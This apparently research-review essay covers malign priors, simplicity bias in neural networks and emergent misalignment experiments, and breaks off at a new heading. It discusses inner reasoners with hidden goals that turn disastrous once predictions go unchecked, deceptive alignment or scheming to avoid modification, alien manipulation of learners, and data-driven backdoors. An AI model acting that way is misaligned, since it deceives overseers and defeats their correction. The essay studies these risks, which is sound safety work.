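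The second is that people asked for a probability although they cared about consequences. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated decisions for every real one, and the real one affects a million times as much as each simulated one. The chance of being in the real case is 1 in 1,001, but the real case contains 99.9% of what is at stake. For example, while writing his post, Matolcsi thought he was probably in a short simulation, which might end with a message of thanks in the sky. He still wouldn't have taken a $100 bet on seeing the message, because the money would be worthless if he won.

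If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many copies of every situation, counting them no longer works, so the Solomonoff prior is used to assign weights instead. The simulators in Matolcsi's story succeed by running many copies, whereas in Christiano's argument a single copy can be enough if it has a short description.

### A learner that doesn't expect to be in the world

Cole Wyeth used to defend the prior by arguing that it gives evidence of simulation the weight it deserves. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) partly withdraws that defence. A Solomonoff learner predicts a stream of bits from outside the world that produces them, and its prior doesn't require any part of that world to be doing the predicting. Before it sees any data, it has no special reason to expect input from a robot's camera instead of from the middle of a star.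 People know that anything reasoning about our universe is inside it, so they aren't surprised that their observations come from a reasoner's position.

The learner treats that fact as a coincidence that takes many bits to describe. A hypothesis about beings who simulate only decision makers describes it in few bits. Wyeth compares the learner to a person who finds it so unlikely that he would be a conscious being rather than a rock that he infers a creator who wanted conscious beings.

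Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The attackers' universe must be simple and must produce life early enough for the time to have a short description. The beings there must care about influencing other universes and have a lot of spare computing power, and they may also have to coordinate with rivals. The target universe must be computable, and the learner in it must be able to work out what the attackers want. The threat should also fade as important moments pass without interference. But the supply of moments with short descriptions runs out very slowly, as it did for the unprecedented events in the KL proof, so the learner might take the threat seriously for many years. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, and he isn't sure whether the question matters for AI safety.

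Naturalized induction is the problem of designing a learner that models itself as part of the world. Research on it continues work that Soares and Fallenstein began, and the problem belongs to a wider set that Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe in *Embedded Agency*.

A naturalized learner could make the anthropic update itself. In the invented example, it would look for the camera only among sensors connected to learners like itself. If locating the camera then took 60 bits instead of 300, the direct description would be 460 bits long, 200 fewer than the indirect one. A comment on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests letting hypotheses refer to the learner's own source code in few bits, so that "the place where this code is running" becomes a short description.

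The post itself argues that naturalized learners would face another danger, which it calls simulation warfare. Aliens could guess what data people will give their learner, build many copies of it, and feed each copy that data followed by a manipulative message. A learner trying to work out which of the learners with this data it is would conclude that it is probably one of the aliens' copies. The aliens could also do this without simulations, by stocking real planets as "zoos" and interfering with what happens there.

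Weighting each learner by the importance of the decision it informs might help, as in Matolcsi's bet. But designers would have to say which parts of the universe matter before the learner has learned anything about it. If they overrated some region, the aliens could give their zoo planets access to it. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* is pessimistic about getting such a measure right. Naturalized induction could therefore remove the advantage in Wyeth's argument and still leave a learner in the same position as Matolcsi's oracle.

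### Better reasoners inside poor priors

In 2020 Christiano argued that better priors also matter for the safety of ordinary machine learning. He claimed that any learner with a poor prior, if it is flexible enough to represent other reasoners, may predict its data best by finding an inner reasoner with a better prior and using that reasoner's predictions.

Suppose the inner reasoner takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the best direct hypothesis but saves 0.01 bits per prediction. It makes up the difference after 500,000 predictions. After 510,000 it is 100 bits ahead, and the learner relies on it almost completely. This shift to the better predictor is what people want from the regret bound.

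An inner reasoner could have a better prior because it can think before it sees the data. For example, it can give little weight to worlds where it would not exist or where nothing it did would matter. Christiano expects the simplest such reasoners to have goals. One that aims to predict well may give bad answers to questions where nobody can check its answers. One with an unrelated goal might also predict well while that is useful, then do something disastrous once people can no longer check its predictions.

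Christiano said he was unsure how serious this would be in practice, but he thought there was a reasonable chance it would cause real trouble. His preferred remedy is to give the learner a prior closer to people's own, so that no inner reasoner can outperform it. Researchers can look for hidden goals in trained networks, but finding one wouldn't confirm the argument about simulated universes, because it could have arisen for other reasons.

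Steiner doubts that agents in the Solomonoff prior have much to do with agents in neural networks. Agents appear in the Solomonoff prior because a short program can run an entire universe for any length of time, whereas they would appear in a neural network because pursuing goals is a useful way of solving problems. He concludes that the Solomonoff case has few implications for AI safety, because nobody has a Solomonoff oracle and training a network of fixed size cannot reward hypotheses far too large for it to run. Xu and Matolcsi also doubt that the Solomonoff case matters in practice. Their doubts do not count against Christiano's wider claim, which requires only an inner reasoner small enough for the learner to run.

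### Speed penalties and cut-offs

Since the argument depends on short programs that run for a very long time, an obvious remedy is to penalise running time. A speed prior does this by dividing a program's weight by the number of steps, t, that it takes:

weight of p = 2^(−|p|) / t = 2^(−|p| − log₂ t)

A speed prior penalises a program by about 10 bits for running a thousand times as long. In the invented example, the indirect program would lose its 40-bit lead if it took a trillion times as many steps as the direct one. It probably would take that many, since life has to evolve in the other universe and then simulate ours. The direct program also simulates a universe from its beginning, so a speed prior would penalise both programs heavily and prefer quick approximations of what is near the camera.

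A quick approximation might still contain a reasoner. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* points out that a compact program could reason abstractly about whether Earth is in a zoo, without running a universe. One reader asked how such a program could know what the aliens would say unless it simulated them. If simulation is necessary, a speed prior would protect against the aliens, but not against an inner reasoner with its own goals.

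Xu also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that a fast program can contain parts that are slower than they need to be. For instance, one quick way to solve a classification task is to search for a neural network and then use it. Searching for the fastest suitable network would take longer, so the fastest program overall may use a network that does more computation than the task needs. That extra computation could serve another goal.

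A simpler approach is a cut-off, where the learner considers only programs of at most N bits that finish within T steps, and gives them equal weight. A computer could in principle run this learner, and a commenter on Wyeth's post points out that a version of the regret bound still holds against every program it considers. The learner can't be universal, by Sterkenburg's generalisation of Putnam's argument, but a low enough T excludes every program that simulates a universe full of scheming beings.

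It also excludes our own universe, which would take far too long to simulate. The learner would have to rely on short, fast programs that predict well, and one of these might be a better learning method with goals of its own. The regret bound does not rule this out, because it limits total error, and such a program could stay within that limit and still be wrong on the one occasion that mattered. Cut-offs therefore exclude the simulated universes but do not refute Christiano's wider claim.

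A stricter penalty might deal with both. Christiano thinks neural networks that never reuse a weight are probably benign, because every step of computation needs its own parameters and training has to set each of them correctly. This leaves little room for a reasoner that does more than the task requires. But convolutional networks, common in image recognition, apply the same weights across an image, and a large enough one could run the Game of Life. The transformers behind current language models also reuse their weights at every position in the text.

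## What measurements show about the priors of neural networks

The Solomonoff prior cannot be computed, but researchers can measure the implicit prior of a small neural network by drawing random weights many times and recording the function each draw produces. The prior probability of a function f, written P(f), is the share of draws that produce it.

The method goes back to Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network had two hidden layers of 40 units each, took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no answer. There are 128 combinations of inputs, and a function assigns an answer to each, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers checked that the network could express almost all of them.

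If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions by frequency, the probability of the one in place r was close to:

P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7 r)

By this formula, the most common function appears in about 1.1% of draws and the thousandth most common in about 0.001%. If the formula holds for every function, which no sample could confirm, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

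The common functions were all simple. To measure this, the researchers wrote each function as a string of 128 bits and calculated its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low for strings that repeat themselves. It serves as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results. Drawing the weights from a different distribution hardly changed the curve. The results fit a bound from algorithmic information theory:

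P(f) ≤ 2^(−a · K(f) + b)

K(f) is the estimated complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. The bound's form resembles the weights in the Solomonoff prior. Because it is an upper limit, it prevents complex functions from being common but doesn't guarantee that every simple function is.

### Weakening the bias

These measurements alone don't show that simplicity bias makes networks generalise, since some other property might be responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by changing the strength of the bias. They used a network with ten layers of 40 units and an S-shaped response curve called tanh. Drawing the weights from a wider distribution weakens this kind of network's preference for simple functions, so they varied the spread from 1 to 8 and sampled 100 million sets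 of weights.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. For any such training set, 2^64 functions (about 18 quintillion) fit the data. Fewer than one in 200 billion of these gets at least 58 of the remaining 64 answers right, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance. When the target function was simple, the networks with a spread of 1 did far better than chance, and those with a spread of 8 did significantly worse than those with a spread of 1. Both did badly on very complex targets.

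The weakly biased network still favoured simple functions enormously. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gave the simplest ones about 10^25 times the average probability. This was not enough, because there are so many more complex functions than simple ones. The number with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−αK), where α is the strength of the bias, then:

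total weight on complexity K ∝ 2^K · 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

| Complexity K | Number of functions | Total weight if α = 1 | Total weight if α = 0.9 | Total weight if α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 10^6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | about 10^18 | 1 | 16 | about 10^12 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 1 | 256 | about 10^24 |

Each column is scaled so that the total at K = 20 is one. At α = 1 the two effects cancel, and a randomly drawn network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. Mingard and colleagues measured something close to this at a spread of 1. A slightly weaker bias leaves most of the prior on complex functions. The team could not make the bias much stronger than usual, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when it is too strong.

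### From random weights to trained networks

Developers usually find good networks with stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training data, rather than by drawing weights at random. To test whether the measured prior still matters after training, Mingard and colleagues used Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each level of complexity by an estimate of how likely functions at that level are to fit m training examples. For a function with error rate ε, this likelihood is (1 − ε)^m. The result predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned, for several target functions and training set sizes. Among functions that fit the training data, training in this small system seems to reach each one roughly in proportion to the share of weight settings that produce it.

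There is less evidence from larger networks. On the standard image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, a wider spread of starting weights again made trained networks generalise worse. On MNIST, the team confirmed that a wider spread also made random networks compute more complex functions. They could not calculate the full Bayesian prediction for networks this large. They claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all, not why one good network performs better than another, and they suspect that the training method adds further biases that matter for models such as GPT-4. The random-weight method can't be used directly on a large language model, because random weights would practically never produce one that could write a sentence.

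### Smooth patterns first

Spectral bias is a separate tendency of networks to fit the slowly varying part of a pattern before the rapidly varying part. If the target is a slow wave with a fast ripple on top, the network's output will typically follow the slow wave long before it shows any ripple.

The two biases often favour the same functions, but not always. A regular, high-frequency wave has a short description, so it is simple by Kolmogorov's measure, but spectral bias makes it slow to learn. Spectral bias also depends on how long training lasts, whereas random-weight measurements involve no training.

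Language models learn in a similar order. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which small transformers first learned which token tends to follow which, then longer phrases, and later structures such as nested parentheses.

### Tasks that the bias does not suit

Parity is hard for neural networks to learn. The input is a string of bits, and the answer depends on whether a particular subset of them contains an odd number of ones. A program for this is short once the subset is listed. But changing any bit in the subset reverses the answer, and a learner that has found all but one of those bits still does no better than chance, so there is no smooth approximation to learn first.

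Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers and plain fully connected networks on parity problems in which only half the bits affected the answer. Both reliably learned the 16-bit version from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. Memorising the examples would have fitted the data just as well, so the networks' biases helped them find the general rule. The transformers did better than the plain networks when some labels were wrong, but worse on longer strings.

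Another of Paren's experiments resembles the situation that worries safety researchers. The data contained five easy parity features, each of which matched the label 60% of the time, and one harder feature that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both plain networks and transformers struggled to use the perfect feature once it was ten bits long, or fourteen if the easy features had only two bits each. With unlimited fresh examples, the plain networks did better, but the transformers often did worse.

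These results mix the effects of a prior with those of limited training time. On an 18-bit problem with a fixed number of training steps, the transformer scored 76% on new cases after training on 8,000 examples and 50% after training on 80,000. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer got a perfect score with 80,000 examples. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters as the plain networks and used different training settings, so the architecture may not explain all of the differences.

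*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the standard transformer suits particular tasks. The researchers replaced some of its fixed response curves with adjustable ones, tuned these for one task, froze them and trained new networks from scratch. On some toy problems, such as adding four-digit numbers, the tuned networks learned two to three times as fast. The tuned curves rarely helped on algorithmic tasks they weren't tuned for, and many did worse than the standard design. For stories, Wikipedia text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over better from one dataset to another. The standard design therefore seems to suit language fairly well and arithmetic badly. The networks were tiny compared with leading models, and the researchers acknowledge that the effects may vanish with more data.

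Changing an image model's simplicity bias can help it with one kind of unfamiliar input and hurt it with another. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) worked with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They strengthened its simplicity bias by lowering a setting called β, which makes the model's response curves smoother, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. They measured the bias by comparing the model's sensitivity to low frequencies, such as broad areas of light and colour, with its sensitivity to high frequencies, such as fine texture. The table gives results for one version of the model.

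| β | Low-frequency sensitivity divided by high | Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newer versions | Accuracy under a gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (standard) | 1.59 | 90.7% | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 91.0% | 40.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 91.8% | 28.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 92.0% | 26.6% |

The attack uses the network's gradients to calculate small pixel changes meant to cause a wrong answer. Stronger simplicity bias improved accuracy on the newer photographs by a point or two but reduced accuracy under attack by almost fifteen. A designer who chose β from the accuracy figures alone would have picked the model easiest to attack. Photographs from wildlife cameras needed a milder adjustment than CIFAR-10 did, and one attack that doesn't use gradients gave mixed results.

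*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends a bias against simple solutions to difficult problems. Machine vision puzzled engineers for decades, so a trivial rule that appears to solve it probably relies on a superficial feature of the training data. One way to apply the idea is to train a small network first. If it succeeds, the data probably contain a shortcut.

### Why should simple functions be right?

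In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) examine benign interpolation, in which a network fits its training data perfectly and still predicts new cases well. They object that researchers move too quickly from the finding that networks favour simple functions to the claim that this explains their success. Mingard and colleagues' paper is among those they discuss.

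Classical learning theory attributes good predictions to limits on what a learner can fit. If a class of functions is too small to fit random data, a good fit to real data is evidence that the learner will also predict new data well. This can't explain the success of large networks. In a 2017 experiment, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels, and standard networks learned the labels almost perfectly. Newer theories therefore attribute good predictions to the network finding a simple function among all those that fit.

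The classical theorems do not link the simplicity of an individual function to accurate prediction, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that does. The classical theorems concern the size of a class of functions, and they apply equally to a small class of very complicated functions, such as the 361 cubics in the earlier counting example. Whether a single function is simple also depends on the language used to describe it. Calling a network's bias toward simple functions "Occam's razor" therefore makes an assumption about the data sound like an established rule of method.

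The closest thing to such a theorem starts from the prior itself. Let P(U) be the probability that a network with random weights gives the right answer on all m training examples. If training picks among the functions that fit in proportion to their prior probability, then the expected error ε on new cases satisfies the following bound, with probability at least 1 − δ:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1 / P(U)) + ln(2m / δ)) / (m − 1)

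Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with yes-or-no labels, and δ is 0.01. If P(U) is 10^−30, the bound limits the error to about 8%. If the prior gives every labelling the same probability, P(U) is 2^−1000 and the bound is about 51%, which is no better than guessing. Valle Pérez and colleagues used an approximation of P(U) to calculate fairly tight bounds for real image networks. The bound guarantees good predictions only when the prior already gives the observed labels an unusually high probability, and it does not explain why the prior should do so. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point about a related family of bounds.

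This doesn't undermine the measurements. Mingard and colleagues showed that weakening the bias makes predictions worse on simple targets, and they acknowledge the no-free-lunch theorems. Why real data suits networks remains unexplained. The world itself might be simple, though this is a sweeping assumption. People might also produce simple patterns through the way they collect and organise data, or the explanation might differ by domain, such as the statistical structure of photographs. This last explanation best fits the results on parity, arithmetic and images. It also means that success with photographs is little evidence that the bias suits human values.

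### Counting the goals that fit

An assistant trained to be helpful might acquire helpfulness as a goal, or it might aim at a proxy such as approval. It might also have some unrelated goal and behave well only because it expects this to stop its developers from changing it, which researchers call deceptive alignment or scheming. All three assistants could behave identically throughout training.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a counting argument for taking scheming seriously. Very many goals would give a capable model a reason to behave well in training, and only a few of them are goals its developers intended, so a model that fits the training data may well have one of the others. Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) makes a related argument. It says that a model with the intended goal has to represent something complicated, whereas a deceptive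 model can have a very simple goal and work out how to behave from its knowledge of training, so if training favours simplicity, it may also favour deception.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise, because far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new cases than succeed. Networks do generalise, so counting functions must be a bad way to predict what training produces.

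The reply succeeds against a count that gives every function equal weight. In the seven-input experiment, such a count puts the chance of a good result at about one in 200 billion, yet trained networks often achieve one. Defenders of the argument, including Hubinger, answer that one should count programs or parameter settings instead of functions. The random-weight experiments in effect do this, and it changes the argument considerably.

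Suppose there are N possible deceptive goals and that it takes log₂ N bits to specify one of them. Let s be the number of bits needed for everything else that makes a model deceptive, and t the number needed for the intended goal. If each extra bit halves the weight, then:

weight of the intended goal = 2^(−t)

total weight of the deceptive goals = N · 2^(−s − log₂ N) = 2^(−s)

The number of goals cancels out, as in the flat distribution over complexity, because each goal takes more bits to specify when there are more to choose from. The relative weight depends on the difference between s and t. If deception takes 30 bits and the intended goal takes 50, deception has about a million times the weight of the intended goal. If the numbers are swapped, it has about a millionth. With a weaker bias, the number of goals matters again. At α = 0.9, a trillion deceptive goals together have about 16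 times the weight of a single deceptive goal that needs no bits to specify.

Nobody knows s or t for a real model. Carlsmith doubts that simplicity makes much difference, because a capable model already has concepts for most of the things it might pursue. Its goal then only needs to point to one of them, and a pointer to "what the developers intended" may be about as simple as any other.

People who expect deception need to estimate what share of the weight settings that fit the training data would produce a deceptive model, and to show that training finds those deceptive settings roughly in proportion to their share. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report that Hubinger and others made a similar point in 2024, writing that the likelihood of deceptive alignment depends on the inductive biases of pretraining and safety training.

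The general success of neural networks isn't enough to support Belrose and Pope's side, because most of it was measured on test examples drawn from the same source as the training data, and a deceptive model would get those right too. More relevant evidence would come from training networks on data that fit both an intended rule and an unintended one, then testing them on cases where the two rules disagree. Paren's data with five shortcuts provide a similar test on a small scale, and there the easy features often prevented networks from learning the right one. But learning a parity feature is different from acquiring a goal. Both sides would also have to define what counts as a goal inside a network, and Belrose and Pope doubt that networks contain goals as separate parts.

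### When a simpler solution beats a more accurate one

Deceptive goals are a special case because they fit the training data perfectly. *You Are What You Eat* argues that training could also settle on a simpler goal that fits the data slightly worse than the intended one. The argument comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, where many parameter settings can give the same behaviour.

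Consider a region of parameter settings around one solution. Let L be the solution's average loss per training example, n the number of examples, and λ a measure of its complexity called the local learning coefficient. For large n, the posterior weight W of the region is approximately:

−ln W ≈ n · L + λ · ln n + a constant

The constant is the same for every region, so the solution with the lower total wins. The term n · L penalises poor fit, and λ · ln n penalises complexity. A solution has a low λ if many nearby parameter settings work almost as well, so that it sits in a broad basin. The fit term grows in proportion to the data and the complexity term only with their logarithm. A simple solution s therefore beats a more accurate, more complex solution c as long as:

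n / ln n < (λ_c − λ_s) / (L_s − L_c)

Suppose the simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher per example and the accurate solution's λ is 50 higher. The right side is then 5,000, and the accurate solution overtakes the simple one at about 54,500 examples.

| Training examples | Penalty on the simple solution for worse fit | Penalty on the accurate solution for complexity | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
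| 1,000 | 10 | 345 | Simple |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 691 | Accurate |

If the difference in loss is ten times smaller, the change happens at about 670,000 examples. A difference that small could easily arise when the two solutions disagree only in rare situations, because most training examples then don't distinguish them.

If the two solutions fit equally well, the simpler one's advantage grows with the data, because the region of good settings around the complex one shrinks faster. This differs from the earlier example of "safe" and "saferous" responses, where training left the relative weight of two equally well-fitting hypotheses unchanged.

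Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to human values. They imagine training a model on a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that define exactly one ideal way to behave. Behaving that way may require many exceptions and fine moral distinctions. A cruder rule that gets most cases right could be much simpler, so the model might learn it first and keep it. They add that developers often compress models to run on phones or robots, which tends to sacrifice accuracy for simplicity and could make the problem worse.

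The theory describes Bayesian learning, but gradient descent does not always find the most probable settings. There is some evidence that gradient descent and Bayesian learning behave alike. Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a regression task and found that they first approached a simple solution that generalised, then later moved to a more complex one that memorised the training tasks. In that experiment, however, the simple solution was the one most people would want.

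The argument also assumes that good behaviour is the complex solution. That may be true if a model has to learn every moral distinction from the specifications, but it is much less true if the model learned most of them from ordinary text during pretraining and only needs to use them. Researchers can estimate λ around a trained network, so they could compare a well-behaved model with one that follows a cruder rule. They would first need an example of each and a reliable way to tell them apart.

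## What fine-tuning experiments show about learned priors

After pretraining, a language model is far more likely to behave in some ways than others. Researchers can probe this learned prior by fine-tuning the model on a narrow set of examples that several behaviours would fit equally well. They then ask it about subjects the examples didn't cover, and its answers show which behaviour it learned.

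### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When the researchers asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, for example, it sometimes listed leading Nazis. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

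In *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology*, Evans told Daniel Filan (2025) that the GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time on pre-registered questions, and about 20% of the time on the eight questions that brought out the effect most strongly. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers in thousands of samples. A model fine-tuned on nearly identical requests with secure code gave them at most 1% or 2% of the time, so training on code alone was not the cause. A copy fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests rarely gave malicious answers to ordinary questions, so emergent misalignment is not just a jailbreak.

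The 6,000 examples fit both an assistant that is malicious only when it writes code and one that is malicious in general. Hardly anyone expected training to favour the second. Evans's team surveyed AI and safety researchers before releasing the results, and he told Filan that "people really did not predict this kind of thing". In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) add that the survey was pre-registered, and they treat the failure to predict the result as a sign of how poorly people understand the inductive biases of language models.

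This is a problem for transparency. A developer could publish all 6,000 examples, and a careful reader would conclude that the model writes insecure code. The reader couldn't tell from them how the model would answer a question about dinner guests, because that depends on what pretraining had already linked together. Publishing the model's weights wouldn't help either, unless somebody knew how to find those links in them. Still, this was one survey about one result, and the team ran it because the result had surprised them, so it doesn't tell us how often experts mispredict fine-tuning in general.

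### Training a model to be harmful in one domain only

To find out why training settles on the general behaviour, Soligo and colleagues needed a model that had learned only the narrow one. They built datasets, including one of bad medical advice, that cause misalignment more reliably than insecure code and leave the model's answers more coherent. In early runs, they fine-tuned a 48-layer model on 6,000 medical examples. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of new medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

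Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not confine the harm to medical advice. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. Reducing the bad advice to a twelfth of the data removed the general misalignment, but the model then rarely gave bad medical advice either.

A KL penalty worked better. GPT-4o turned each medical example into a parallel one in another domain, such as finance. During fine-tuning, the team penalised the model for departing from the original chat model on these parallel examples:

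loss = log loss on the bad medical advice + β · KL divergence from the original model in other domains

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. When β was too low, the general misalignment seemed to vanish but returned when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made. The model had learned the general behaviour, and the penalty was only suppressing it. With a higher β, scaling up the changes no longer brought the misalignment back.

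| Training data | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice alone | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted to one part in twelve | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with a strong KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

Repeating a few examples many times could also produce a narrow model, though a much less effective one. Some of these models gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

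### Why training prefers the general solution

The team could now compare a narrow and a general solution to the same task. They made three such pairs, all of which changed the network at layer 24. In one pair, fine-tuning trained a single vector that is added to the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In the other two, it trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, which was larger in one pair than in the other.

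The researchers first measured efficiency, which means reaching a low loss with a small change to the network. They measured the size of a change by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They rescaled each solution to a range of norms and recorded its loss on the medical training data. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than that of the general solutions. A preference for small norms works like a prior. If the prior over changes is a bell curve centred on zero, doubling a change's norm quadruples the penalty on its log probability.

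To measure stability, they disturbed each solution x with noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

If y has the same norm as x, the norm stays the same and only the direction changes. With ε = 0.6, for instance, x′ is 0.8x + 0.6y. Noise damaged the narrow solutions faster in all three pairs. When the team removed the KL penalty from narrow models and kept training them on the same medical data, the models became generally misaligned.

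One objection is that the narrow models were trained under an extra penalty, so they would be expected to fit the medical data less well. The last test partly answers this. The narrow model already gave bad medical advice, and nothing in the medical data required it to change its answers on other subjects, yet training still moved it to the general solution.

It is still odd that general malice fits medical data better than medical malice does. The team's suggested explanation, untested at the time, was that a narrow model has to recognise a question as medical before it misbehaves, and even occasional failures to do so add heavily to its log loss. Suppose a general model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.90 on every question, for a loss of 0.15 bits. A narrow model gives it 0.95 on 98% of questions but 0.001 on the 2% it fails to recognise. Its average loss is 0.27 bits, although it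 does better on nearly every question. If this is right, the general solution has a higher likelihood as well as more prior weight.

Soligo and colleagues also found that the general solution affects the model's predictions on pretraining data more than the narrow one does. This fits the idea that pretraining had already built a broad concept of bad behaviour, which fine-tuning only had to strengthen. The finding doesn't explain why bad medical advice and admiration for dictators belong to the same concept.

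Evans gave a less technical account in an interview with Qureshi (2026). In his account, a chat model plays a character, the assistant, and fine-tuning selects a character who would give the answers in the training data. Pretraining text includes plenty of people who are bad in many ways but hardly anyone who is scrupulously ethical except when writing Python, so the second kind of character has a much lower prior probability. Evans added that nobody has a full explanation yet.

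### Old names for birds

If this account is right, the effect should not be limited to harmful behaviour. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a name used in the 19th century but not today. After three passes, the model often answered as if it were living in that century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said that the United States had 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. Similarly, a model they trained to use the old German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as though it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s.

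Betley and colleagues explain the bird result with Bayes' rule, which weighs each hypothesis by its likelihood times its prior. Let D be the 208 examples, and consider three hypotheses about the assistant:

- M: it is a modern assistant.
- C: it speaks from the 19th century on every subject.
- B: it speaks from the 19th century about birds and is modern otherwise.

The modern assistant has by far the highest prior, but it would almost never give only archaic names. If a 19th-century speaker is 50 times as likely as the modern assistant to give each answer in the data, the 208 examples together favour the 19th-century speaker by a factor of 50^208, or about 10^353. That would overcome almost any prior in favour of the modern assistant.

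That leaves C and B. They make identical predictions about birds, so P(D | C) = P(D | B), and the likelihoods cancel:

P(C | D) / P(B | D) = P(C) / P(B)

The data therefore do not favor either hypothesis, just as training on safe responses could not distinguish the "safe" and "saferous" hypotheses. If B takes ten more bits to specify than C, C keeps its ten-bit advantage throughout training.

A possible reason for C's higher prior is that GPT-4.1 had presumably read many texts by or about people in the 19th century, and none by people who act as if they live in that century only when someone mentions birds. Fine-tuning was also brief and changed few weights, so the model probably had to rely on concepts it already had. Betley and colleagues point to the medical experiments, where the narrow behaviour needed a larger norm, but they did not measure this for the birds. They acknowledge that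 explaining a result afterwards is different from predicting it, and they doubt that a general predictive theory will be easy to find.

The Bayesian account is also only approximate. If it were exact, a few ordinary examples should be enough to rule out C. Suppose C gives a modern answer to a question about the present day a probability of 1/32, and B gives it a probability close to one. Each such example then reduces C's ten-bit lead by about five bits, so two are enough to eliminate it. But in the medical experiments, models became generally misaligned even with five good answers on other subjects for every bad medical one. An ideal Bayesian learner would soon have preferred the narrow hypothesis. Fine-tuning takes a limited number of small steps from an existing network, and it seems to give the learned prior more influence than Bayes' rule would.

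Betley and colleagues also show that an attacker with some control over the training data could exploit this kind of generalisation to make a model harmful.

### Predicting the outcome from the earlier model

If the learned prior matters this much, a model's state before fine-tuning should help predict its behaviour afterwards. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), using two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. They recorded the activations each question produced before the harmful fine-tuning and used them to predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to that question would be. On held-out questions, the activations accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores. Activations from the pretrained model, before any training as an assistant, also accounted for a share in this range.

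The pretrained model's answers were a weaker predictor. Their scores typically correlated at about 0.3 with those of the misaligned model, which corresponds to 9% of the variation. The fine-tuning data also matter, since different datasets made the same model fail on different questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also describes 29 learning-rate schedules for one model and dataset. None fitted the harmful data as well while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere, which agrees with the finding that the narrow solution is hard to reach.

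A simpler predictor is how close a question is to the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, averaged the activations that the fine-tuning prompts produced in the original model and measured each new question's distance from that average. The closer a question was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The mean correlation across 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73. This somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best. Distance also did not predict what happened when they reworded a question or added random tokens to its end.

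Li and colleagues use this result to argue against the idea that the model adopts an evil character. When they told the original models to act evil, distance had no consistent relationship with how evil the answers were, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models. This counts against a complete switch of character, but Evans had not proposed one. He told Filan that the insecure-code model was much more malicious when a question resembled its training data, and suggested that training stops pushing the assistant's character further once the model reliably writes insecure code.

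### Changing what the model saw first

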